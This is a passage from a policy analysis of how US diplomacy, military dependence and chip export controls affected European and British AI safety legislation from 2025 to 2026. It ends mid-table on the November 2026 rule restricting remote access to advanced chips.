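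The withdrawal of the AI liability directive also had strong domestic causes. Member states had not agreed on a text in more than two years, and the EU had meanwhile adopted a revised law on defective products that covers software. A Commission official told a parliamentary committee on 18 February that the withdrawal was mainly due to difficulties with the proposal, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, denied that the Commission had yielded to Trump and said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive (Dataconomy). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who supported the directive, blamed industry lobbying. These explanations compete, but each could account for the withdrawal without an American demand.

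Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but finds that the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit, which seems about right. On the fourth check, the EU kept the two laws that Vance had criticised by name, so it conceded only something that many European companies also wanted.

Losing the directive was a modest setback for AI safety. Voss distinguished the directive, which would have applied after harm had occurred, from the AI Act, which aims to prevent it. The prospect of lawsuits can still make a developer more careful, but it works least well for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more in compensation than it owns.

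### Britain's AI bill

Britain's planned AI bill had much more to do with severe risk. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that the bill would have required these companies to give their models to the government's institute for testing. That requirement would have been an AI safety rule in the full sense, and one of very few outside the EU.

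The bill was already falling behind schedule before Trump won the presidency. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, mentioned only "appropriate legislation" on the most powerful models. By mid-January 2025, a lawyer who advised on AI had heard from sources that a consultation was "waiting to be released", according to Newsio's *The UK wants to do its own thing on AI regulation* (2025). The government still did not publish it.

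Soon after the Paris summit, the press reported that ministers had put the bill off until at least the summer. *Computing* attributed repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new American administration. According to *TechRepublic*, anonymous Labour sources told the *Guardian* that ministers wanted to please the administration. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, asked whether the bill's absence was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk.

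The US had not publicly asked for the bill to be dropped before these reports appeared, so the case fails the first check. But the reports describe a government guessing what Washington would dislike, a kind of influence this check misses. On timing, American politics cannot explain the government's vagueness in July 2024, but it could explain why a consultation that was ready in January went unpublished.

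The government also had domestic reasons for delay. It wanted AI investment to raise economic growth, and by the summer of 2025 ministers were considering a wider bill that would also settle a bitter dispute over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work. On the fourth check, Britain kept its digital services tax and its online safety law, and later announced a ban on social media for under-16s, so it was willing to displease Washington on some issues. Still, dropping an unpublished bill is much easier than giving up tax revenue. Fear of an American reaction probably helped to delay the bill in early 2025, but it is less clear that the bill would otherwise have passed.

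The UK government's delay to its AI bill gradually became a decision not to introduce one. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). The next month a member of the House of Lords asked for a timetable for legislation on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Another member complained that the government had produced neither the promised consultation nor a draft law in 18 months (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

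Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer and gave the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. Narayan told Reuters that the AI Security Institute could examine almost every Western frontier model before its release, and that the United States was the only other country that could. He was willing to consider regulation if it would help keep that access.

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn, after reports that AI agents from American companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Narayan responded at the Labour Party conference, as Breese (2026) describes in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and energy to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He said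 he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position, because a developer who copies protected work risks a lawsuit but is not forbidden to train. Copyright law also would not require anyone to test an American model before selling it in Britain.

On 12 October the government set out a plan that did not include a frontier AI bill. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that ministers had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. That wording suggests that access had been in some doubt. Narayan also raised the possibility of adding AI measures to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and aimed to protect essential services. In a speech that day, *Building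 a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

A week later the government tabled an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith is right, Britain may acquire through a cyber law some of the power it had once planned to take in an AI bill, though ministers would still have to choose to use it.

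On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a more direct reason for having no AI law. He told the BBC that if Britain took a legal step on frontier AI, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty and said that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said that making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett (2026), *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, disagreed and argued that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

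Reynolds's explanation is convenient for a government that has broken a manifesto promise, because it puts the blame abroad. But Narayan's statement in October suggests the fear is genuine. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had also warned in July that it was unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would get access to the most advanced AI. Since early 2025, the stated worry had changed from annoying a new president to losing access to the models.

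### American objections to the EU code of practice

The US government made a much more specific request about Europe's AI safety rules. The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can more easily show that it is obeying the law. In April 2025, a few weeks before the final version was due, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code as drafted. It also lobbied European governments.

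The Commission published the final code on 10 July, about ten weeks late. The safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, still required developers who signed it to:

- write a safety framework that defines in advance which levels of risk they will accept;
- assess at least four specified risks, including loss of control and cyber offence;
- report to the AI Office on how they have assessed and reduced a model's risks;
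- use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe;
- report serious incidents, within two days in the case of serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

The drafters softened some provisions. Their third draft, for instance, moved large-scale discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one. But they published that draft in March, before the American letter, and technology companies had been lobbying for a lighter code from the start. The US request passes the first check more clearly than any trade threat against Europe does, but the main safety duties stayed in the code. The letter therefore contributed, at most, to the delay and to some details of the wording.

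American companies did not all share their government's objection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, saying it went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers testing for severe risks, and criticised other parts, especially the copyright rules on training data.

The Commission also resisted calls that summer to postpone the Act's deadlines. In July it reaffirmed its timetable despite talk of a "Trump effect", according to Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025). Four months later, in the AI Omnibus, it proposed delaying the high-risk rules but left the start date of the general-purpose model rules unchanged.

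### Instructions to diplomats and visa bans

The State Department's wider campaign mostly targeted platform law. In an August 2025 cable, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in Europe to build support among governments and regulators for repealing or amending the Digital Services Act. They were to bring up its costs for American companies and its effects on free speech. In a second cable, in February 2026, the department told diplomats to oppose foreign laws that require companies to keep data within a country, partly because such laws could limit AI and cloud services.

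Neither instruction concerned tests for severe risk, but both show how lobbying can have more influence than a public speech. EU laws need the support of member states as well as the European Parliament, so an embassy that persuades a few national ministries can help block a proposal or start a campaign to amend an existing law. However, the Digital Services Act remained in force, and in December 2025 the Commission fined Musk's platform X €120 million under it.

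Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, under a policy Rubio had announced in May against foreigners involved in "censorship" of Americans. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner whom American officials held responsible for the Digital Services Act. The others worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed, Clare Melford, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon. Ahmed already lived in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

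Unlike a tariff, a visa ban targets an individual, so it gives a regulator a reason to worry about conferences, future jobs and relatives in America. It may have the most effect on people who have not yet been banned. An official might choose a less exposed post, or a campaigner might write a milder report, and neither would need to give the United States as the reason.

The Commission condemned the bans and continued enforcement, opening its investigation of X over Grok in January 2026. Breton had overseen the drafting of the AI Act as commissioner, but the American complaint against him was about online speech. If Washington used visa bans against people who fine AI developers or test their models, it could discourage experts from working on AI safety rules. The December 2025 bans are not evidence that it has used them this way.

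### How diplomacy can work without a threat

Officials drop most proposals long before a minister has to defend them. They choose a few options to develop and leave out those that seem eccentric or impossible. Foreign diplomats can influence this choice by changing either of two beliefs.

A speech can change what governments consider normal. At the 2023 summit in Britain, governments had treated testing for severe risks as an ordinary part of AI policy. After Vance's speech, an official who proposed compulsory testing had to explain why a country with a much smaller AI industry should regulate it more strictly than the United States did. Simmons and colleagues would class a government's decision to drop the idea for this reason as emulation rather than coercion.

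The other belief is about what is feasible. An official may want a testing law but expect developers to withhold their models or Washington to retaliate. British policy in December 2026 looks more like this. In the same week that Reynolds rejected a legal duty, the head of MI6 called for testing before release to become the norm. British leaders still wanted testing, but the business secretary no longer thought a law could safely require it.

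Vance's speech alone could not have created either belief. At the same summit, President Macron of France also called for less red tape, which many European companies had wanted for years. The United States also had no consensus on light regulation. Lewis Silkin reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. A European official who took the speech as the settled American view would have been wrong, but could still have dropped a proposal because of it.

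This kind of influence is hard to measure because its usual result is that nothing happens, and governments often do nothing for other reasons. Suppose that a researcher begins with even odds on whether fear of American displeasure influenced Britain's AI bill. If it did, the chance of a delay might have been 90 percent. If it did not, the chance might still have been 60 percent, since governments regularly miss their own timetables. After seeing the delay, the researcher should put the probability of American influence at

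(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

The delay has raised the estimate only from 50 to 60 percent. The anonymous press reports should raise it further, but their sources may have had reasons to embarrass or excuse ministers.

Dated drafts of the British consultation would be better evidence of American influence. The case would be much stronger if the version that was ready in January 2025 included compulsory testing and one written after the Paris summit did not, especially if officials had recorded their reasons. If Britain had quietly dropped the testing duty before Trump's election, Vance would have been criticising a policy that no longer existed.

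## Dependence on American military protection

A government that softens a digital rule to avoid a tariff can say so openly, as Canada did. Admitting that it fears losing American troops is more awkward, because Russia would learn that the alliance is shaky and Washington would learn what concessions it could get in return for protection. Military dependence may therefore influence regulation while leaving even less evidence than diplomacy does.

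### How protection enters the decision

Most European allies rely on the United States for things they cannot quickly replace, such as troops on their territory, air defence missiles and satellite intelligence. They also want American help for Ukraine to continue. This dependence can affect digital regulation even if nobody mentions a link, because an official who is about to fine an American company may suspect that an angry president will be less willing to help.

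The bargaining model can include this fear. Let *S* be the cost of losing American protection and *q* the amount by which refusing a demand raises the chance of losing it. The government now concedes if

*p* × *T* + *q* × *S* > *V* + *R*

In the earlier example, a government refused to give way to a tariff threat worth €6 billion because conceding would have cost it €7 billion. Suppose that losing American military protection would cost it €200 billion, and that refusing raises the chance of this by one percentage point. That adds 0.01 × 200 = €2 billion to the expected cost of refusing, for a total of €8 billion, so the government concedes. The €200 billion is invented, but any realistic figure would be very large. The decision can therefore depend on a tiny change in *q*, which nobody can measure.

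In the EU, the Commission imposes fines on platforms, but the loss of American military protection would fall on individual member states. If Washington withdrew soldiers from Poland over a fine, it would punish a government that had not imposed it. The Polish government would then have a strong reason to lobby the Commission, much as a carmaker does when it faces a tariff over a dispute about another company's app store.

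Evidence that military dependence affects allies' AI rules takes three forms. In an explicit link, an American official says that military support depends on how an ally regulates. In an implied link, neither side states a condition, but officials weigh military support and regulation together. In anticipatory self-restraint, a government avoids a measure because it expects the United States to object.

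### American statements linking defence to online speech

JD Vance made the best-known explicit link between American military support and the EU's treatment of X, Elon Musk's social network, in September 2024, when he was a candidate for vice president. Mediaite's *JD Vance Says U.S. Support For NATO Should Be Linked to EU* quotes him as telling a podcast host that American support should come "with certain strings attached". He said an EU official had threatened to arrest Musk for giving Trump a platform.

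Vance raised the issue again as vice president. DW reported that in February 2025 he asked whether American taxpayers would stand for having thousands of troops in Germany if people there could go to jail "for posting a mean tweet". In the same appearance, he said the United States would keep important alliances with Europe.

More US officials and politicians linked American military protection to EU regulation in December 2025, after the Commission fined X. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau complained that the United States was in a military alliance with "the very countries attacking us via the EU" (Lima-Strong (2025), *Europe's X Fine is Fueling GOP Angst Toward NATO*). Senator Mike Lee, who wants the United States to leave NATO, asked what consequences the EU should face while Americans held up its "security umbrella". Landau also accused European countries of praising cooperation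 when they wore their "NATO hats" and working against American interests when they wore their "EU hats", an inconsistency he said "cannot continue" (The Star (2025), *Senior US diplomat calls EU policies bad for trans-Atlantic partnership*).

These statements are real but vague threats. None specified how many troops would leave, which law Europe had to change, or by what date. They were mostly about online speech and did not mention tests for severe AI risk, although Landau's complaint about EU "agendas" is broad enough to cover them. The administration also weakened the threat when it told allies, in its new national security strategy, to take primary responsibility for defending their own regions. A European government that expects American forces to leave anyway has less reason to give up a law to keep them.

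### Ukraine in the trade talks and the case against X

The best evidence that security worries changed a European decision concerns tariffs. *EU Security Concerns and the U.S.-EU Trade Deal* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2025) collects statements that EU officials made about why the EU accepted the Turnberry trade deal in July 2025. Sabine Weyand, the Commission's top trade official, said the EU had decided that "we needed to hold the U.S. close to us in security terms". António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, said escalating a tariff dispute during a war on Europe's border would have been "an imprudent risk". Ursula von der Leyen disagreed, saying of trade and security that "there is no linkage between the two".

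Bernd Lange, who chaired the European Parliament's trade committee, went further than Weyand or Costa. He said Trump had repeatedly hinted during the talks that the United States could end its support for Ukraine if Europe rejected his demands, and that the EU's trade commissioner had confirmed this to him. Lange's account is second-hand, and he was a critic of the deal.

Officials defending an unpopular agreement also have a reason to cite Ukraine, because it is a more dignified excuse than weakness in trade. *Saving Ukraine requires talking tough to Trump on trade, too*, a commentary from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that the deal was never about Ukraine and that von der Leyen wanted to keep the member states united and protect German carmakers. Security and these other aims could both have played a part. Even on Weyand's account, the EU gave up a better tariff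 deal for security but kept its digital laws.

The European Commission opened a case against X under its digital rules in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, but did not impose a fine until December 2025. According to The Irish Times' *How Trump protects Big Tech from Big Brussels* (2025), critics accused Commission president Ursula von der Leyen of delaying to avoid angering Trump, first during the tariff talks and then while European leaders were trying to stop him from siding with Moscow in a peace settlement. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told the newspaper that an American demand for digital concessions in return for helping Ukraine would be the "worst case scenario". His remark implies that Washington had not yet openly made such a demand.

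Officials gave another explanation for the delay, telling AFP that they wanted a watertight case because they expected X to go to court (*EU could hit X with fine before 2025 ends*, 2025). *EU's X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics* (Newman, 2025) also attributes the delay to procedure. The timing of the fine partly supports this explanation. It came in early December, when the EU was scrambling to influence an American plan for ending the war in Ukraine, and a Commission governed by fear for Ukraine would have waited longer.

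The size of the fine is harder to interpret. In September, Commission officials had expected several hundred million euros, but the final figure was €120 million, which the Commission called proportionate. Fear of Washington might have lowered it, but so might the ordinary legal caution officials had described.

*U.S.–E.U. trade tensions simmer*, a New York Times article carried in The News Today, describes EU officials in February 2026 as still weighing whether enforcement was worth further irritating Washington while the American role in the Ukraine war was uncertain. This is the reporter's description, and the article quotes no official who had held back a decision for that reason. Von der Leyen said the same month that Europe would "not flinch", and the Commission continued its investigations of Google and Meta.

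### Poland, the Baltic states and France

If military dependence makes governments cautious, the countries closest to Russia should be more cautious than France, which has its own nuclear weapons. Scott finds that Poland and other eastern states are indeed less willing than France to cut ties to American technology, often for national security reasons.

The most detailed evidence concerns a proposed digital tax in Poland. In a speech in Warsaw in September 2019, Vice President Mike Pence thanked Poland for rejecting the tax and confirmed an increase in American forces there from 4,500 to 5,500, according to a White House transcript. The thanks surprised Poles because their government had not announced any decision on the tax, according to the China-CEE Institute (2019). A senior Polish official then confirmed that no work on it was under way. Pence's speech also covered gas, visas and 5G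 networks, so it does not establish that Poland gave up the tax in return for troops.

Poland took up the idea of a digital tax again in 2026. In July, Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister in charge of digital affairs, admitted that several ministers feared a 3 percent tax would damage relations with the United States (Wprost's *Gawkowski nie odpuszcza nowego podatku* (2026)). When an interviewer asked him to choose between the tax and a permanent American base, he said that he wanted the base but that Poland did not have to choose, since Britain, France and Italy had digital taxes and still got on well with Washington.

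His admission is unusually direct evidence of caution inside a government, but the ministers were not only anticipating US pressure. Trump had threatened 100 percent tariffs over digital taxes the month before, so they may have been as worried about exports as about American troops. The ministry still published the bill on 31 July, with expected revenue of about 31.7 billion złoty over ten years, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji chce nowego podatku. Budżet ma zyskać na nim miliardy* (2026).

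The bill is still far from becoming law, and President Karol Nawrocki opposes it (Interia Biznes, *Wicepremier uderza w Karola Nawrockiego*). The tax would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before Trump's term is due to end, and companies could reduce their payments by investing in Poland. In late November, Prime Minister Donald Tusk spoke in favour of a digital tax at EU level (Money.pl, *Tusk chce podatku dla cyfrowych gigantów. Wskazuje na jedną przeszkodę*, 2026). An EU tax would appeal to Poland because Washington could not easily single the country out for punishment.

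Poland, meanwhile, had offered to cover infrastructure costs for a permanent American base and pay $15,000 a year for each American soldier (Raufoglu, in *Poland Offers Financial Incentives To US As Talks On Military Base Advance*). By September Trump was reporting "major progress" on the base, according to CBS News' *Trump touts plan for new U.S. base in Poland*. For 10,000 soldiers the annual payment would be $150 million, a fraction of the revenue expected from the digital tax. Allies can also please Washington by spending more on their own forces. The Carnegie Endowment notes that every NATO member except Spain agreed in 2025 to raise defence spending to 5 percent of GDP. A government with these options may not need to make concessions on digital rules as well.

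The evidence on the Baltic states is thinner. *Rebalancing the Transatlantic Defense-Industrial Relationship* (Besch, Brown and Uzan, 2025) describes north-eastern European countries that face an acute threat as pragmatic about depending on the United States. The paper is about the defence industry, though, and a country can keep buying American missiles while supporting strict rules for American AI developers.

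Economics could also explain much of the difference between France and the rest. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *The path to digital autonomy* identifies France as the strongest advocate of a "Buy European" policy, which would suit its own technology firms. CEPA's *Europe's Digital Leaders Call for Tech Sovereignty* notes that small, open economies from Finland to Portugal have traditionally resisted restrictions that favour European suppliers. Portugal is far from Russia, so a need for American protection is less likely to explain its position. Ireland is not in NATO, but it hosts the European headquarters of most large American technology companies, and its government was the most vocal in calling for restraint during the 2025 tariff dispute. In The Irish Times' *Can Europe break free of American tech supremacy?* (2025), Polish digital official Dariusz Standerski gave a practical reason for caution,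 saying that to buy European, "you need to have something to buy".

### What the demand for Greenland changed

Giving way on digital rules makes sense as a defence policy only if it makes American protection more reliable. In August 2025, the Carnegie Endowment observed that European trade concessions had neither ended the dispute over digital rules nor brought any real reassurance about security. In early 2026, Trump demanded Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. Allies that could face American threats to their own territory had less reason to think that concessions would keep them safe.

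In the model, this lowers *q*, the extra risk from refusing. If the government in the example thinks that refusing raises the chance of losing protection by only a quarter of a percentage point, because the protection is unreliable either way, this risk adds €0.5 billion to the cost of refusing instead of €2 billion. Refusing then costs €6.5 billion, less than the €7 billion cost of conceding, so the government refuses.

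*Three strategic dilemmas facing Europe in the ongoing US-Russia-Ukraine negotiations*, a paper from SCEEUS, a Swedish research centre on eastern Europe, finds that the Greenland crisis damaged the credibility of American guarantees to Ukraine. It also warns that Washington could still demand Greenland or similar concessions in return for further support. A country with no other protector, however, may respond to such doubts by paying more for American protection, and Poland made its offer for American soldiers after the crisis.

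Two workshops that Scott ran for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, are the main evidence that the Greenland demand changed digital policy. They were held in May and June 2026 with 14 to 18 people each, from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. One was about police access to electronic evidence across borders, and the other was about digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology a country depends on. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders*, which reports the results, quotes one participant who described a "material shift" in how EU governments saw the United States. Participants considered the Greenland demand more consequential than over a decade of friction about digital regulation.

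Participants also described effects that outsiders can partly check. They said talks on an EU-US agreement about electronic evidence had been well advanced before Trump returned to office but were now frozen. A ministerial meeting planned for June had disappeared from the public calendar without explanation. Distrust of the United States had come to outweigh technical and legal assessments of risk in debates about digital sovereignty, just as Brussels was preparing its technology sovereignty package. Participants still disagreed about whether Washington would ever cut Europe off from American cloud services.

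Workshops like these can reveal how people close to policy explain a change, including doubts they would not express in public, but not how common those views are. Scott chose the participants, who included representatives of Microsoft, a supporter of the project. Because remarks were anonymous, readers cannot tell whether one came from a minister's adviser or a lobbyist. Both meetings took place months after the crisis, when participants could easily have attributed to it decisions that had other causes. Neither meeting was about AI safety rules, so harder attitudes to cloud providers may be weak evidence about the treatment of frontier developers.

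### Whether an ally has dropped an AI safety rule for this reason

No ally is publicly known to have dropped an AI safety rule to keep American military protection, and some evidence suggests that dependence on that protection does not weaken allies' rules. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, days after the trade deal that Weyand explained by the need to keep the United States close. South Korea, which hosts tens of thousands of American troops, let its AI safety duties take effect in January 2026. France, which needs American protection less than most allies, joined Germany and Italy in 2023 in resisting binding rules for general-purpose models, largely to help European developers such as Mistral.

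These cases make it unlikely that military dependence alone determines AI safety policy, but it could still have a smaller influence, such as weakening a draft or slowing an investigation. Britain is the hardest case to judge. It relies on the United States for intelligence and for the missiles that carry its nuclear warheads, but when Jonathan Reynolds explained why Britain had no frontier AI law, he spoke of losing access to models. He did not mention defence, but he would have had good reason to leave it out even if it had mattered.

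A dated objection from a defence or foreign ministry to a particular testing duty, followed by the duty's removal from the draft, would be better evidence. Governments usually keep such advice secret. Even with the document, a researcher would have to separate fear for the alliance from fear of tariffs, since the same administration was threatening both. Separating them will become harder as AI becomes part of defence. Allied access to cyber-capable models was already an issue at the NATO summit in July 2026.

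## Dependence on American chips

The United States controls the export of advanced AI chips by law and publishes the rules, so the conditions for buying them are easier to find out than the conditions for keeping American troops. A government that relies on those troops can only guess which of its decisions might lead Washington to withdraw them. The chip rules have changed several times since January 2025, but their main purpose throughout has been to keep China from getting the chips.

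### Why American law applies to chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, relies on Taiwan's TSMC to make its chips. A chip can go from TSMC's factory to a data centre in Germany without entering the United States. American export law still covers it because of the foreign direct product rule, which extends the law to goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, so the rule would also cover a powerful AI chip designed in Europe.

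Until January 2025, the version of this rule for AI chips covered only shipments to certain groups of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, then extended it to the whole world in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

American law also applies to a chip after its first sale. Moving the chip from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a country, can require a US licence. A Malaysian company that sells servers containing these chips to another Malaysian company may therefore need the US government's permission.

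This legal reach gives the US influence through export licences. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the type of chip, its destination, where the buyer is headquartered and how the buyer plans to use it. The seller usually applies, and BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, such as security measures or limits on who may use the chips. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules risks up to 20 years in prison. Many foreign buyers are beyond the reach of American courts, but BIS can put them on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell them controlled goods. Losing a supplier could do more harm than a fine to a data centre that has to replace its chips every few years.

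Export law therefore gives Washington the legal power over chips that Farrell and Newman consider necessary for a chokepoint.

### The Diffusion Rule

President Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with large exceptions that depended on the country.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
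|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | 18 destinations, including ten EU members, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | No licence for local companies that certified they would follow the rules |
| Most other countries | More than 100, including the other 17 EU members | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, and more for approved data centre operators |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Almost none, as before |

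BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Each country in the middle group could receive up to 790 million TPP. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equated this with 50,000 advanced chips, so each chip counted for about 15,800 TPP.

A company that passed a security review could go well beyond the national cap. Its own limit in each country would rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or from roughly 40,000 to 320,000 chips. BIS chose these figures to keep such companies about 12 months behind the computing power needed to train the most advanced models. American cloud companies could also build abroad under a general approval, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that they had to keep at least half of their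 computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country in the middle group.

The rule restricted trade within the EU's single market, where goods normally move freely. A Dutch company could buy as many chips as it liked, but first it had to certify that it would not pass them on to companies outside the top group without American permission. It also could not rent a Polish developer enough computing power to train a frontier model. Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule divided EU countries into tiers, in a debate previewed by the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Poland was the largest EU country in the lower tier. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, predicted little effect on Poland in the short term but possible damage later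 to its ability to develop advanced models.

The European Commission protested on the day the United States announced the rule. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and said the two officials looked forward to discussing the matter with the next administration.

Countries in the middle group could double their cap to about 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement with Washington in which they promised to protect the chips. According to the White House, governments that signed would align their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The White House also hoped that the arrangements would create "shared values regarding the development, deployment, and use of AI". A later administration could have used that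 phrase to bring up an ally's AI laws, although the White House did not include AI laws in the three policy areas it listed.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, but that month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions protests from industry and allies. Allied pressure may therefore have helped to change American policy, although chip companies also wanted to sell more chips and Trump was already discarding much of Biden's AI policy. BIS promised a replacement without settling what it would contain, and the old rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

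### Selling to allies instead of rationing them

In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order to promote American AI abroad. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), the Commerce Department was to set up an American AI Exports Program for full-stack packages like those in the AI Action Plan, including applications for fields such as health care and farming. The packages still had to comply with export controls. CNAS quotes the plan's aim as ensuring "our allies are building on American technology".

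Selling more chips could give Washington more influence than rationing them. A country that has only been refused chips can look for other suppliers, but one that runs its hospitals on an American package would have to replace the models and software as well as the chips. In the bargaining model, each package raises *T*, the harm to the ally if Washington carries out a threat. In the order, Trump also told the State Department to encourage "pro-innovation" regulation in partner countries. He did not make such regulation a condition of sale, but the instruction connects chip exports to an ally's AI law more closely than anything in the Diffusion Rule.

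In the joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would try to make the exports easier once those requirements were in place.

The agreement between the EU and the United States is the clearest written exchange of chips for a change in European rules, in this case rules on technology leakage. Both sides' commitments are loosely worded. The EU only "intends" to buy the chips, most of which private companies would have to order, and the United States only promises to "endeavor" to help. The sequence still favours the United States, because the EU has to tighten its security first.

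In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an alliance around the AI supply chain, from critical minerals to chips. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that France dropped its objections after the EU received informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls on chips. France was also concerned about ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration. He mainly asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal promise.

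The EU had therefore agreed to protect the chips it bought and kept some freedom over the machines it sold, but it still did not know whether Washington would keep supplying chips. Reiners, who wants the United States to offer guarantees, thinks Washington prefers to keep its allies loyal while reserving the right to use its dominance when convenient. But cutting off a large market would hurt American companies. Reiners points out that in 2025 the administration relaxed controls on some Nvidia chips even for China, arguing that Chinese customers would otherwise turn to Huawei. The same reasoning makes a general ban on sales to Europe unlikely, so *p* is probably low even though *T* is high. European governments might still worry, because the United States briefly cut off foreigners' access to some frontier models in June 2026.

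### The November 2026 rule on remote access

American chip controls had a large gap because a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could legally rent them in a foreign data centre. BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

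Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, made the gap politically embarrassing. It had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across South-East Asia and supplied computing power to Chinese companies. American officials also suspected it of diverting chips to China. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after it was disclosed that he had had an affair with Megaspeed's former top executive, whom the United States suspected of spying for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its new rule four days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

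The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. It created two separate licence requirements:

- **Use:** anywhere in the world, suppliers need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
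- **Destination:** suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. At the earlier figure of 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 760 chips, or fewer if they are the newest ones. According to Morrison Foerster, operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several linked data centres.

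Suppose a company in Singapore with no Chinese parent orders 2,000 of these chips for a data centre. It wants to rent some to a Chinese AI developer and the rest to local banks. The company's ownership now determines what it needs permission for.

| What the company does | Either owner, before | Singaporean owner, after | US-headquartered owner, after |
|---|---|---|---|
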